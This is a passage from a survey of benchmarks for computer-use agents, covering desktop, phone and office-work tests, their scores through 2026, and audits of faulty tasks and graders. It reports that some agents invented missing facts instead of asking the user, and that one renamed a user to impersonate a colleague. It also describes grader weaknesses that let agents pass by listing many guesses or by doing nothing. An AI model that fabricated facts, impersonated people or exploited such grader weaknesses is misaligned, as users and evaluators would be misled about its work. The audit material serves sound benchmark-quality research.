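Developers also publish their own scores. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review* lists the figures from Anthropic's launch announcement: 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026), and Fable 5 followed in June. Opus 5, a later model, has a verified score of 83.4%, the same as Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's verified score is one point higher than Anthropic's figure, within the margin of error of about 3.6 points.

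Changes in the test explain only part of the rise from 12% to 86%. The 2024 agents were allowed 15 steps, and most of the recent ones are allowed 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. OpenAI's o3 scored 9.1% with 15 steps and 23.0% with 100. Claude Sonnet 4, however, did slightly worse with 100 steps than with 50.

### Scores for systems with several components

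| Date | System | Main model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Agent S2.5 | o3 | 56.0% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | – | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Agent S3, ten attempts per task | GPT-5 | 69.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, ten attempts per task | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | – | 90.2% |

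CoACT-1 had 150 steps and the others 100. All except Agent S2.5 could run code as well as click and type.

The December 2025 result was the first verified score above the students' 72.36%, but only by a fraction of a point. Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task and chose one to submit. With GPT-5, this raised its score from 62.6% for a single attempt to 69.9%. The method suits a virtual machine, which the harness can reset between attempts. It would be much less useful for a real booking or payment, where the first attempt has consequences.

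Pointer Agent gives a clearer idea of what a framework can add. It scored 81.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model, compared with 72.1% for the model alone. Some of that 9.4-point difference probably comes from the agent's ability to run code.

Intelligence Indeed, a company in Hangzhou, holds the record. Its founder, Sun Linjun, credits the harness, including how it divides up tasks and recovers from errors, more than the underlying model. 赵 (2026), in the local news report *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, writes that on the 361-task version the system passed all 24 Ubuntu tasks and 24 of the 26 GIMP tasks. It scored 78.81 points on the 93 tasks that combine applications. If each task is worth one point, that is about 85%, so these tasks remained harder than average.

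Zhao puts the system 6.6 points ahead of the next best, but Fable 5's result on 1 August had already reduced the lead to 4.2 points. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 4.7 points, so the lead is likely but not certain. Sun also describes 90% as the point at which agents become reliable enough for industry. OSWorld can't support that claim, because its tasks are mostly short and few come from industry.

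### Checking the steps as well as the result

A single score at the end of a task gives developers little information about why an agent failed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether an agent met each one. The judging draws on 67,000 human annotations. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this measure in September 2026, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

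Partial credit usually raises a score, so the lower figure is surprising. It may be lower because agents sometimes reach the right result while skipping the listed subgoals. If so, some of the difference comes from the strictness of the test, as it did with Mind2Web's recorded paths. The breakdown is still useful for diagnosis, because an agent that misses buttons needs different training from one that wastes steps on irrelevant actions.

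The August leaderboard predates the strongest models of late 2026. Developers now tend to report those models' scores on OSWorld 2.0, a successor released in June 2026 with longer tasks. OpenAI did so for GPT-6 Astra, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* also lists Claude Fable 5.1.

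## 2023 to 2025: tests on phones

Google researchers released a large set of recorded phone sessions in July 2023. In May 2024, a month after OSWorld, they released AndroidWorld, which tests agents in working software. In December 2025 a group at Alibaba published MobileWorld, whose tasks are longer and usually involve more than one app. A phone screen shows less at once than a desktop, but the agent often needs more steps and has to use gestures such as swipes and long presses.

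### Android in the Wild

*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 715,142 episodes, each consisting of an instruction, the screenshots a person saw and the actions they took. The researchers wrote some of the instructions, took others from a dataset based on Google's help pages for its Pixel phones, and had a language model generate more. Crowd workers carried them out with a mouse and keyboard on emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone. The researchers told the workers to imagine that a friend had asked them to do the task. Each episode started on a random screen, so the workers also had to find their way to the right app.

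Workers also picked clips of two to five screens from recorded sessions and described what each clip achieved, such as "add item to cart". This produced single-step tasks that nobody could have demonstrated from the home screen.

| Part | Episodes | Different instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Google apps, such as Gmail and Calendar | 625,542 | 306 |
| Shopping websites | 28,061 | 13,473 |
| Single steps, mostly from the shopping sessions | 26,303 | 15,366 |
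| Installing apps and logging in | 25,760 | 688 |
| General questions and other apps | 9,476 | 545 |

The dataset is less varied than its size suggests. About 87% of the episodes repeat 306 instructions for Google's apps, and about 95% of the distinct instructions come from the shopping and single-step parts.

Like Mind2Web, the test compares each proposed action with a recorded one, but it relies only on screenshots. A tap matches if its distance from the recorded tap is within 14% of the screen's size, or if both taps fall in the same enlarged box around a piece of text or an icon. A scroll matches if it runs along the same axis as the recorded one, so scrolling up would match scrolling down. The partial score is the share of actions that match, and the complete score requires all of them to match.

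The best model, trained on the recordings, had an average partial score of 73.1%, which fell to 59.7% on apps and websites missing from its training data. People who checked a small sample of its runs judged more of them correct than the complete score indicated. For example, the automatic rule counted it as an error when the model pressed the phone's back button and the recording used the app's own.

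### AndroidWorld's phone and graders

Christopher Rawles also led the work on *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a live test with 116 task templates for 20 apps. Some of the apps come with Android. The rest are open source, and most of those have more than a million downloads. The apps had to work without a login and keep their data on the phone so that the researchers could reset and inspect everything.

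Every task runs on an emulated Pixel 6 with fixed versions of Android and the apps, and the clock always starts at 15:34 on 15 October 2023. The agent receives a screenshot and the accessibility tree. It can tap, long-press, swipe, type, open an app, or go back or home. The step limit is about twice the number of steps a person needed, and ranges from 10 for turning Bluetooth off to 120 for saving a route on a map.

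The graders mostly use the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool that can read the phone's files, settings and databases. If the task is to send a text message, the grader checks the message database for the right number and wording. A few tasks, such as starting the stopwatch, leave no record to check, so their graders read the screen. When the task is to answer a question, the grader compares the agent's answer with the expected one. Some two-part tasks, such as turning on Wi-Fi and opening an app, give half credit for each part.

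### One template, two tasks

One template reads "Add the following expenses into the pro expense", followed by a blank for the details. A random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices, determines what goes in the blank. Suppose two seeds produce these tasks:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Expense | Bookshelf, $40 | Lunch, $12 |
| Category | Housing | Food |
| Finding the category | Visible when the form opens | Hidden until the agent swipes the row of categories sideways |
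| Grader looks for | The bookshelf entry in the app's database | The lunch entry in the app's database |

An agent that had memorised one sequence of taps and words would pass the first version and fail the second. The new details can also make the task harder. In Rawles and colleagues' tests, the agent could add expenses in visible categories but consistently failed with hidden ones, because it never discovered that it could swipe sideways to reveal them. A benchmark with one fixed expense would have shown only the success or only the failure.

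AndroidWorld's random parameters vary only part of the test. Thirteen of the settings tasks, such as turning Bluetooth off, have no parameters. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that AndroidWorld does not separately vary the look of the interface or the data already in the apps. AndroidWorld also has no automatic check that every generated version of a task is possible.

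### Results in 2024

The team's agent was called M3A. After each action, it compared the screens before and after and wrote itself a short summary.

| Agent | Model | Input | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | GPT-4 Turbo | Accessibility tree | 30.6% |
| M3A | GPT-4 Turbo | Tree and screenshot with numbered elements | 25.4% |
| M3A | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Tree and screenshot with numbered elements | 22.8% |
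| SeeAct, adapted from the web | GPT-4 Turbo | Tree and screenshot with numbered elements | 15.5% |
| People | – | The screen | 80.0% |

The human score of 80% comes from two software engineers, who had one attempt per task. Most of their errors were misreadings or small slips, such as a wrong file extension, so their score is a poor estimate of the highest possible one. The agent had trouble with sliders and text selection, and it forgot information it needed to carry from one app to another.

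With three other sets of random details, the best agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%, but chance alone could produce a seven-point spread on 116 tasks. A second experiment gives better evidence that the details matter. The researchers ran the agent 20 times on each of five tasks with the same details, then 20 times with new details each time. The agent never added an expense or edited a note successfully with the fixed details, but it completed both tasks fairly often when the details varied. Depending on the details, editing a note could mean adding a line at the top or replacing the whole text, and to replace the text the agent must first long-press, select and delete it.

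### Scores up to November 2026

In December 2025, *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described AndroidWorld as close to saturation because several systems had passed 90%. By 9 November 2026, the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, according to *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026). Each of those five scores came from a single run by the system's own developers.

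Favreau and colleagues, most of them at the company Minitap, tested their own system more carefully, on three seeds they had not used in development. It averaged 98.0% and solved 109 of the 116 tasks on all three seeds. But they allowed up to 400 steps per task, far more than the original limits, and had improved the system on other versions of the same templates. The harness made a large difference. An earlier version of the system, which divided the work among five model-based components, scored 79.4% on 90 of the tasks, while a single agent using the same main model scored 41.7%.

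Other systems scored much lower when outsiders ran them. FinalRun has a published score of 97.4%, but *AndroidFlux* (2026) measured 71.6% and *Coati* (2026) measured 59.9%. The underlying models may have differed, which could explain part of the gap. *Coati*'s own agent averaged 86.5% over three runs.

General models also score below the specialised systems. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) lists 80.2% for Gemini 3.1, 70.7% for GPT-5.4-Pro and 56.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), Opus 4.7 reached 71.8% by typing commands without using the screen.

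A perfect score also requires results in the exact form the scripts accept. *ScopeAct* (2026) found that the official graders reject valid results for five templates. For example, the phone displays 100% brightness at any internal value from 249 to 255, but the script accepts only 255. Correcting these checks changed at most 12 of 348 results per agent.

### The same task in another app

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) varies the app, which AndroidWorld's parameters leave fixed. The instruction and the required result stay the same. For instance, an agent may be asked to set a 6 p.m. alarm in a different clock program. The benchmark pairs 100 templates with 52 apps, 11 of them from AndroidWorld.

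Across 11 agents, the average success rate was 38.7% in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 29 points on the templates from AndroidWorld. Giving the agents a list of sub-goals made little difference, probably because the list didn't include where to find anything in the unfamiliar app.

A person confirmed that each task was possible in each app, but Tran and colleagues didn't show that the new apps were equally easy to use. Some of the 11-point drop could therefore come from harder apps. Even so, a high AndroidWorld score is weak evidence that an agent can do the same errand in whichever app the user has.

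### MobileWorld's longer tasks

MobileWorld has 201 tasks, and 62.2% of them use more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld. One task is to rename every file in the Downloads folder in order of creation date. Another is to find the three most expensive items in a shopping basket and add up their prices.

Kong and colleagues wanted to test agents on apps that depend on a server, which AndroidWorld had excluded. They ran open-source substitutes on their own machines, with Mattermost in place of the work chat program Slack, Mastodon in place of X, and an adapted shopping app called Taodian in place of Taobao. This let them restore each server's data before a task and read it afterwards. They grade 95 tasks by checking a database and 74 by checking files on the phone. For the other 32, they use the agent's written answer or events that modified apps record.

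The tasks come in three kinds:

- **Screen only (116 tasks).** The instruction contains everything the agent needs.
- **Asking the user (45 tasks).** The researchers removed a necessary detail. The agent might have to email Kevin, whose address is nowhere on the phone. It can put questions to a simulated user, played by GPT-4.1, who knows the missing fact.
- **External tools (40 tasks).** The agent can call services outside the phone, for example to fetch the latest changes to a code repository, and then emails the result from the phone.

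A GPT-5 agent averaged 27.8 actions per task on MobileWorld, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld. The often-quoted MobileWorld figure includes failed attempts, which were limited to 50 actions, as were successful ones. MobileWorld's tasks are clearly longer, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference because a lost agent can keep acting until it reaches the limit.

### MobileWorld results

For the general models, a small second model turned descriptions such as "the Send button" into screen positions. Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS, a model trained to operate interfaces, produced the positions itself.

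| Model, December 2025 | All tasks | Screen only | Asking the user | External tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.7% | 54.0% | 62.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3% | 55.6% | 24.4% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8% | 47.8% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 20.9% | 26.3% | 32.4% | – |

(GPT-5's three category scores would average about 55%, so the category figures probably leave out some tasks.)

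Gemini 3 Pro was slightly ahead on the screen-only tasks but far behind GPT-5 on tasks that required asking the user for information. It asked an average of 0.36 questions on those tasks, compared with 1.11 for GPT-5. Agents that didn't ask sometimes invented the answer. One had to find the driving distance from the user's home town to Tianjin, and assumed the town was Shanghai. Another agent lost track of which files it had renamed and started renaming them again.

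People confirmed that each task was possible, making up to five attempts at each, but Kong and colleagues didn't report a human success rate. It is therefore unclear how far 51.7% falls below an ordinary phone user's success rate.

Most later scores are for the screen-only tasks, which now number 117, so they are comparable with Gemini 3 Pro's 55.6%. In July 2026 the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model's score as 82.1% with 50 steps and 85.5% with 100. The model is from Alibaba, which also built the benchmark. *Trace2World* (2026) lists Kimi-K3 at 74.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 70.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 67.5%. These scores show fast progress on long tasks, but they exclude tasks where the agent has to ask for missing information.

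### What phone tests sample

The table counts tasks by the kind of app they use. Tasks that use several apps appear more than once.

| Kind of app | AndroidWorld (116 tasks) | MobileWorld (201 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 17 | 30 |
| Email | 0 | 61 |
| Text messages | 7 | 41 |
| Social network | 0 | 41 |
| Files | 2 | 32 |
| Notes | 18 | 0 |
| Team chat | 0 | 18 |
| Shopping | 0 | 16 |
| Phone settings | 15 | 7 |
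| Recipes | 13 | 0 |
| Personal expenses | 9 | 0 |

Nearly all of these are consumer tasks. People use email and team chat at work, but sending a message in Mattermost takes no more training than sending one to a friend. The AndroidWorld task closest to office work is picking the reimbursable items from a list and entering them in an expense app. MobileWorld's tasks are longer and vaguer than those in earlier phone tests, and therefore harder, but they don't require much more occupational knowledge.

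Neither suite includes the phone apps that many people use only for work, such as those couriers use to confirm deliveries, nurses to record doses, engineers to file inspection reports with photographs, and managers to approve leave. These apps usually need a company login and keep their data on the company's server, so AndroidWorld's selection criteria exclude them. MobileWorld's method could include them, but only if researchers found or built a realistic substitute for each one.

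The Android part of *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer suite, covers much the same kinds of app: mail, chat, calendars, contacts, notes, documents, music, shopping and settings.

As with live websites, researchers can't read the databases behind commercial apps. *AndroidDaily* (2026) uses a model to judge runs in these apps, and its developers checked 879 of the verdicts by hand. The judge passed 274 runs, but 86 of them, nearly a third, had failed, often because the judge missed a small mistake such as a wrong item. The true success rate was 24%, but the judge's verdicts gave a rate of 31%. Tests of a company's internal apps would face the same problem unless the company let researchers read its records.

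## 2024: the first tests built from office work

Tests of office work are as old as OSWorld, so benchmarks did not simply move from consumer tasks to professional ones. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) came out in March, a month before OSWorld, and tested agents on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support, human resources and customer service. In July, *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) combined those tasks into longer workflows. In December, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gave agents jobs in a simulated software firm. Also that year, τ-bench and CRMArena covered customer service and the management of customer records.

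### WorkArena's forms, lists and catalogues

ServiceNow researchers led the work on WorkArena, a benchmark with 33 types of task. Agents attempt the tasks on a free developer copy of the company's platform, which runs on ServiceNow's servers. ServiceNow had more than 7,000 customers in 2023, including 85% of the Fortune 500.

| Kind of task | Types | What the agent does | What the grader checks | GPT-4o, 2024 |
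|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering lists | 6 | Builds a filter with one to five conditions | The list on the page | 0.0% |
| Sorting lists | 6 | Sorts by up to three columns | The list on the page | 10.0% |
| Forms | 5 | Creates a record with up to 26 fields | The new entry in the database | 40.0% |
| Service catalogue | 9 | Orders equipment with given options | The order in the database | 77.8% |
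| Dashboards | 4 | Reads figures from charts | Key numbers and labels in the answer | 62.5% |
| Menus | 2 | Opens an application, or logs in as another user | The page reached or the user logged in | 60.0% |
| Knowledge base | 1 | Finds a fact in company articles | The answer, against accepted wordings | 80.0% |
| All | 33 | – | – | 42.7% |

The instructions come from templates, as in WebArena, and there are 19,912 versions. One version asks for six "Sales Laptops" with Adobe Acrobat, Slack, Zoom and some other programs, but without Photoshop. The agent opens the hardware catalogue, picks the laptop, sets the options and quantity, and clicks "Order Now". The grader then looks up the order in the database and compares the item, quantity and options with the values used in the template.

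Each type of task also comes with an "oracle", a script that completes the task by controlling the browser. Running the oracle confirms that the task is possible and helps the researchers find tasks that a ServiceNow update has broken.

For the knowledge base, Drouin and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 articles, each containing one invented fact, such as the password to a conference room. GPT-4 also wrote the questions about these facts. The researchers then checked that the weaker GPT-3.5 could answer every question from the article, in case GPT-4 had written ambiguous questions that only GPT-4 could answer.

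### Why GPT-4o failed at filtering

No model completed any filtering tasks. Drouin and colleagues attribute this to ServiceNow's unusual list controls, which hide the filter behind an icon and make the user add conditions one at a time. The step limit probably contributed too, because agents had 15 steps, with one action per step for GPT-4o, and the oracle averaged more than 15 actions on five of the six filtering types. But GPT-4o completed only 10% of the sorting tasks, which took the oracle about eight actions, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

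WorkArena's instructions include every value the agent has to enter, and Drouin and colleagues say the tasks mostly require general knowledge, so the benchmark tests the use of business software more than business expertise. Its forms are awkward in ways a consumer site would try to avoid. For example, marking an incident as resolved makes another field compulsory, and some fields are hidden behind tabs.

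### From single tasks to workflows

WorkArena++ chains these basic operations together. To onboard a new employee, the agent creates a user account, orders a laptop from the catalogue and assigns it to the new user. There are 341 workflows, and each comes in two versions, L2 and L3, which makes 682 tasks. (The original WorkArena is L1.)

One workflow is to clean up duplicate expenses. In the L2 version, the instruction lists the steps:

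1. Open the list of expense lines.
2. Filter it for descriptions that contain a certain code.
3. Delete the duplicates and keep one.

In the L3 version, the instruction is just "Please complete the following task." The browser shows a ticket, which is how the platform usually assigns work, and the ticket refers to an article in the company's knowledge base. The agent has to find the article, apply its expense rules, and then close the ticket.

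The largest group, 156 workflows, involves decisions based on data, such as choosing the investments with the highest total return within a budget. Another 66 involve planning, such as sharing work more evenly among employees. Another 52 contain an impossible request, such as one that mentions a form field that doesn't exist, and the agent has to say that it can't be done. The rest test whether the agent can retrieve information or remember it from one page to the next.

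### Volunteers and GPT-4o on the same tasks

Boisvert and colleagues ran each agent on 235 tasks per level, with up to 50 steps. They also recruited 15 volunteers to attempt 49 tasks per level.

| Who | Tasks per level | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 235 | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with screenshots | 235 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Volunteers | 49 | 93.9% | 93.9% |

(The paper's text gives GPT-4o's overall score on the smaller set as 2.1%. Its table has that figure for L2 alone, so the overall score should be about 1%.)

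GPT-4o, run without screenshots, passed seven tasks in the full L2 set, all of them memory tasks. The agents sometimes invented buttons that would have finished the job in one click, or repeated an action that had no effect. On L3 they might start by trying to edit locked fields in the ticket.

The test favoured the volunteers in several ways. A panel on their screen showed whether the task was complete, and they had no limit on actions. Several volunteers changed a ticket's status without saving it, so the organisers reminded everyone to click "Update". Eleven of the 15 had worked at ServiceNow, although nearly half said they were using the product for the first time. These advantages may have added something to their score, but they can't account for a gap of more than 90 points.

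The volunteers trained by watching a 15-minute video and trying out the platform for 15 minutes. That this was enough to reach 94% suggests the tasks require little occupational knowledge. Any company rules are given in the instruction or the knowledge base. The result is good evidence that agents in 2024 could not follow an office procedure with many steps, but little evidence of whether they had the judgement of an accountant or an IT manager.

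### Scores on the ServiceNow tests in 2026

Lù and Reddy reported the best later results in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (April 2026). They used BrowserGym, the harness that Drouin and colleagues had released with WorkArena.

| Model | WorkArena L1 (330 tasks) | WorkArena++ L2 (185 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.7% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58.5% | 21.1% |
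| Qwen3.5-27B | 57.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on WebArena's sites | 51.5% | 9.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on L1 than the 73.3% that Enomoto and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1 in the same month, but the two studies gave the models different views of the page. On L2, scores rose in two years from about 3% to Gemini 3 Pro's 41.6%. Lù and Reddy did not run L3, where the agent has to find the procedure itself.

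The last row of the table suggests that some skills learned on other sites carry over to business software. Lù and Reddy trained the small Qwen model on 2,322 successful runs by Gemini 3 Pro on WebArena's self-hosted sites, none of which use ServiceNow. Its L1 score rose by 18 points, evidently because filling in a form or searching a table is similar enough across sites for the training to help. Its L2 score rose by only 7.5 points, and it still failed nine in ten of the longer workflows.

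### A simulated software firm

In TheAgentCompany, the agent acts as a new employee at a fictional start-up that makes databases and AI tools. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, host the company's internal websites on their own machines, as WebArena does. GitLab holds the code, ownCloud the documents, Plane the project plans, and RocketChat the staff messages. The agent also has a workspace with a browser and a Linux terminal.

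Language models play the agent's colleagues. Each one has a profile with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities, and replies to messages in RocketChat. In one task, the agent has to arrange a meeting between two engineers. It asks both when they are available and learns that Emily Zhou is free on Wednesday and Thursday, and Liu Qiang only on Thursday.

Xu and colleagues criticised earlier benchmarks for reflecting what computer scientists do. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks in each, and estimated each occupation's economic value by multiplying its number of workers by their median salary. General managers, software developers, financial managers and registered nurses ranked among the highest. They excluded jobs with a lot of physical work, such as nursing, and chose a software company as the setting because it employs people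 in several of the remaining occupations.

The occupational data had less influence on the tasks themselves. The researchers wrote the 175 tasks by consulting O\*NET's lists, drawing on their own work experience and brainstorming with language models. Software engineering accounts for 69 tasks and finance for only 12. Twenty people, including professional engineers and two senior human resources and administrative staff, spent about 3,000 hours on the work.

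Some of the tasks are clearly professional. One finance task is to complete a section of Form 6765, which American companies use to claim a research tax credit. The agent works from the company's accounts, its research wages and the official instructions, and has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions.

### The partial-credit formula

Each task has several checkpoints worth different numbers of points. The score for a task is

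$$S = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Half of the credit therefore depends on finishing the whole task.

One of the paper's examples concerns a sprint, a short fixed period of work on a software project.

| Checkpoint | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next sprint | 2 of 2 |
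| Notify the people responsible for them | 1 of 1 |
| Copy the code and run a script that measures how much of it the tests cover | 1 of 2 |
| Write a report and share it on ownCloud | 0 of 2 |
| Revise the report after the manager's comments | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 4 of 8 |

The agent copied the code but couldn't run the script, and it never produced the report. Its score is

$$S = 0.5 \cdot \frac{4}{8} + 0.5 \cdot 0 = 0.25$$

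With seven points it would have scored 0.44, and with all eight, 1.

Most checkpoints are short programs that inspect files, websites or messages. Some check the steps an agent takes as well as the result. In one project management task, the agent earns a point for opening Plane's analytics page. In 51 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet grades answers that simple keyword checks can't assess. The same model plays the colleagues and was one of the agents tested, so it sometimes graded its own output.

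### Results by job type

In December 2024 the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully completed 24.0% of the tasks and had a partial score of 34.4%. The version Xu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 added newer models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 30.3% of tasks completed and a partial score of 39.3%. The formula implies that Gemini earned about 48% of the available points on average, but only about a quarter of those on the tasks it failed.

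| Job type | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, binary completion | Gemini 2.5 Pro, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28 | 39.3% | 52.6% |
| Software engineering | 69 | 37.7% | 45.1% |
| Human resources | 29 | 34.5% | 45.0% |
| Data science | 14 | 14.3% | 20.1% |
| Administration | 15 | 13.3% | 19.2% |
| Other | 8 | 12.5% | 20.2% |
| Finance | 12 | 8.3% | 21.6% |

Gemini completed one of the 12 finance tasks, and the Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 1.5% to 35%. Grouping the job types gives firmer evidence. Gemini completed 47 of 126 tasks (37%) in the top three rows, but only five of 41 (12%) in data science, administration and finance combined.

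Administrative tasks look easier to most people than programming, yet agents do worse on them. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because developers have concentrated on coding, for which public training data is plentiful, while companies keep their administrative records private. That is plausible, but the harness probably also lowered the scores, since an agent stuck at a pop-up has little chance to show whether it understands a budget. Gemini completed only 12.9% of the 70 tasks that use ownCloud, where a welcome message often blocked the agent because it read pages as text and failed to click the "x" to close the message.

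Gemini completed 29.1% of the tasks that use RocketChat, close to its overall rate, so communication was less of an obstacle for it than the paper's general discussion suggests. The agents did make some odd social mistakes. One couldn't find the person it was supposed to ask, so it gave another user that person's name.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 30.3% in 2025, is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so a current agent would probably score much higher.

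### One vendor and an invented office

Both WorkArena suites run on a single company's product, ServiceNow, so a low score may reflect its peculiar controls and a high score may not carry over to another company's platform. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* also notes that researchers can't save and restore an exact copy of the remote system, and that WorkArena varies the details of a task but doesn't separately vary the interface or the existing data. WorkArena++ partly addresses these limitations by creating a new user account for each task and applying the colours and logo of one of ten invented companies.

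TheAgentCompany is easier to reset, but its simulated staff are probably more cooperative and predictable than real colleagues. They can also give the agent wrong information. In one conversation, an engineer says that Chen Xinyi works on the front-end team, while the staff list has Chen as the human resources manager. Xu and colleagues checked the 41 tasks that involved simulated staff in an early version and found a problem caused by the role-playing in only one run.

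The files are another simplification. When a task needed data that the company didn't have, the researchers added it, so the office is partly arranged around the tasks. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested the effect of such an arrangement on eight tasks in a different simulated company. It gave agents either everything an employee could see, which was 775 files for four of the tasks, or a small selection prepared for the task, typically nine items. Pass rates were higher with the selection in seven of the eight tasks, by 8.4 points on average, mainly because agents more often found the evidence they needed. The effect in TheAgentCompany could be larger or smaller.

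Xu and colleagues had people complete every task to confirm that it was possible, but did not measure how often people succeed. Tasks took from ten minutes to several hours, and testing enough qualified professionals would have cost too much. A score of 30% therefore can't be compared with a competent employee's, whereas GPT-4o's score on WorkArena++ can at least be compared with the volunteers'.

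None of the three benchmarks requires a specialist desktop application. The WorkArena suites run entirely in a browser. TheAgentCompany adds a terminal, and some of its engineering tasks, such as building and starting a database server, need no graphical interface at all. Later projects have extended TheAgentCompany's simulated firm. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) uses the firm's four services to test agents with a large set of software tools, and *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) adds financial work. None of these tests, including the later ones, covers engineers' design programs, accountants' ledger software or film editors' suites.

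## 2025 and 2026: audits of tasks and graders

A benchmark score is accurate only if the tasks are possible and the graders judge the results correctly. In 2025 and 2026 several groups checked both, mostly on OSWorld and WebArena. They found impossible tasks and graders that failed correct work or passed incomplete work. They also found that agents can do a large part of OSWorld with scripts, with little use of the graphical interface. Researchers disagree about whether that should count.

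### Epoch AI's review of OSWorld

The research group Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld in 2025, after that July's repairs. One reviewer sorted all 361 tasks and a second checked a random sample, so the shares below are estimates. A task can appear in more than one row.

| Finding | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| A terminal alone is enough | About 15% |
| Scripts can replace much of the intended screen work | A further 30% |
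| The task has a serious error | About 10% |
| The task depends on live data from the internet | About 10% |
| The instruction has changed since July 2025 | About 10% |

Most of the tasks are short. Epoch AI used step counts from OSWorld-Human and put the median at six actions, the number needed to fill the background of an open picture with green. Only 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, marking a set of multiple-choice exam papers and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104. The reviewers concluded that a near-perfect score would mean an agent can do simple, realistic tasks in popular open-source programs on Linux.

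The serious errors take several forms:

- **A wrong reference answer.** One task asks for a price calculated from a table. The stored answer is 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27.
- **A grader that is too strict.** A car rental task gives only the dates, but the script also requires pickup and return at noon.
- **A grader that is too lax.** A user with a spreadsheet at 260% zoom asks to zoom out a little. Any reduction passes, even to an unreadable 10%.
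- **No request for action.** A user describes a browser problem and asks what to do. An agent that answers the question fails, because the script checks whether it changed the setting.

A 10% error rate makes small leads hard to interpret. About 36 tasks had serious errors in 2025, while the top two verified results of August 2026 were about 15 tasks apart. The error rate doesn't cap scores at 90%, because these errors can raise an agent's score as well as lower it.

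Many other instructions are ambiguous without being broken. In one task, the agent must align the first text box on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving the box or the text inside it, and on two of the slides the "first text box" is part of a group. One reviewer thought the task was impossible to interpret, while the other correctly guessed what result the grader would accept. Epoch AI noticed that people who knew the conventions for slides or code found fewer instructions ambiguous. An agent's score therefore partly reflects how well it guesses what someone meant, a skill that is useful in an assistant but separate from operating the software.

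### A checklist for benchmark developers

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the validity of a task from the validity of its grading. A task is valid if agents with the intended ability can complete it and agents without that ability can't. Grading is valid if it passes an agent exactly when the agent has done the task.

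The customer service benchmark τ-bench shows how a task can fail this test. In some of its airline tasks, a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the booking unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld. They found invalid tasks in seven, invalid grading in seven, and weaknesses in how all ten reported results.

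WebArena's phrase checks ignore extra text, so an agent can pass by listing many possible answers. The judge model also accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

In OSWorld, by contrast, they found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, which they estimate lowered one agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 percentage points. That is probably an upper limit, because the 13 tasks make up 28% of the section, and the agent would have lost that much only if it could pass all of them once they were repaired. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the loss would be at most 3.5 points. The estimate applies to OSWorld before its July 2025 repairs.

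Their checklist recommends specific remedies:

- Accept equivalent wordings of an answer, but reject lists of guesses.
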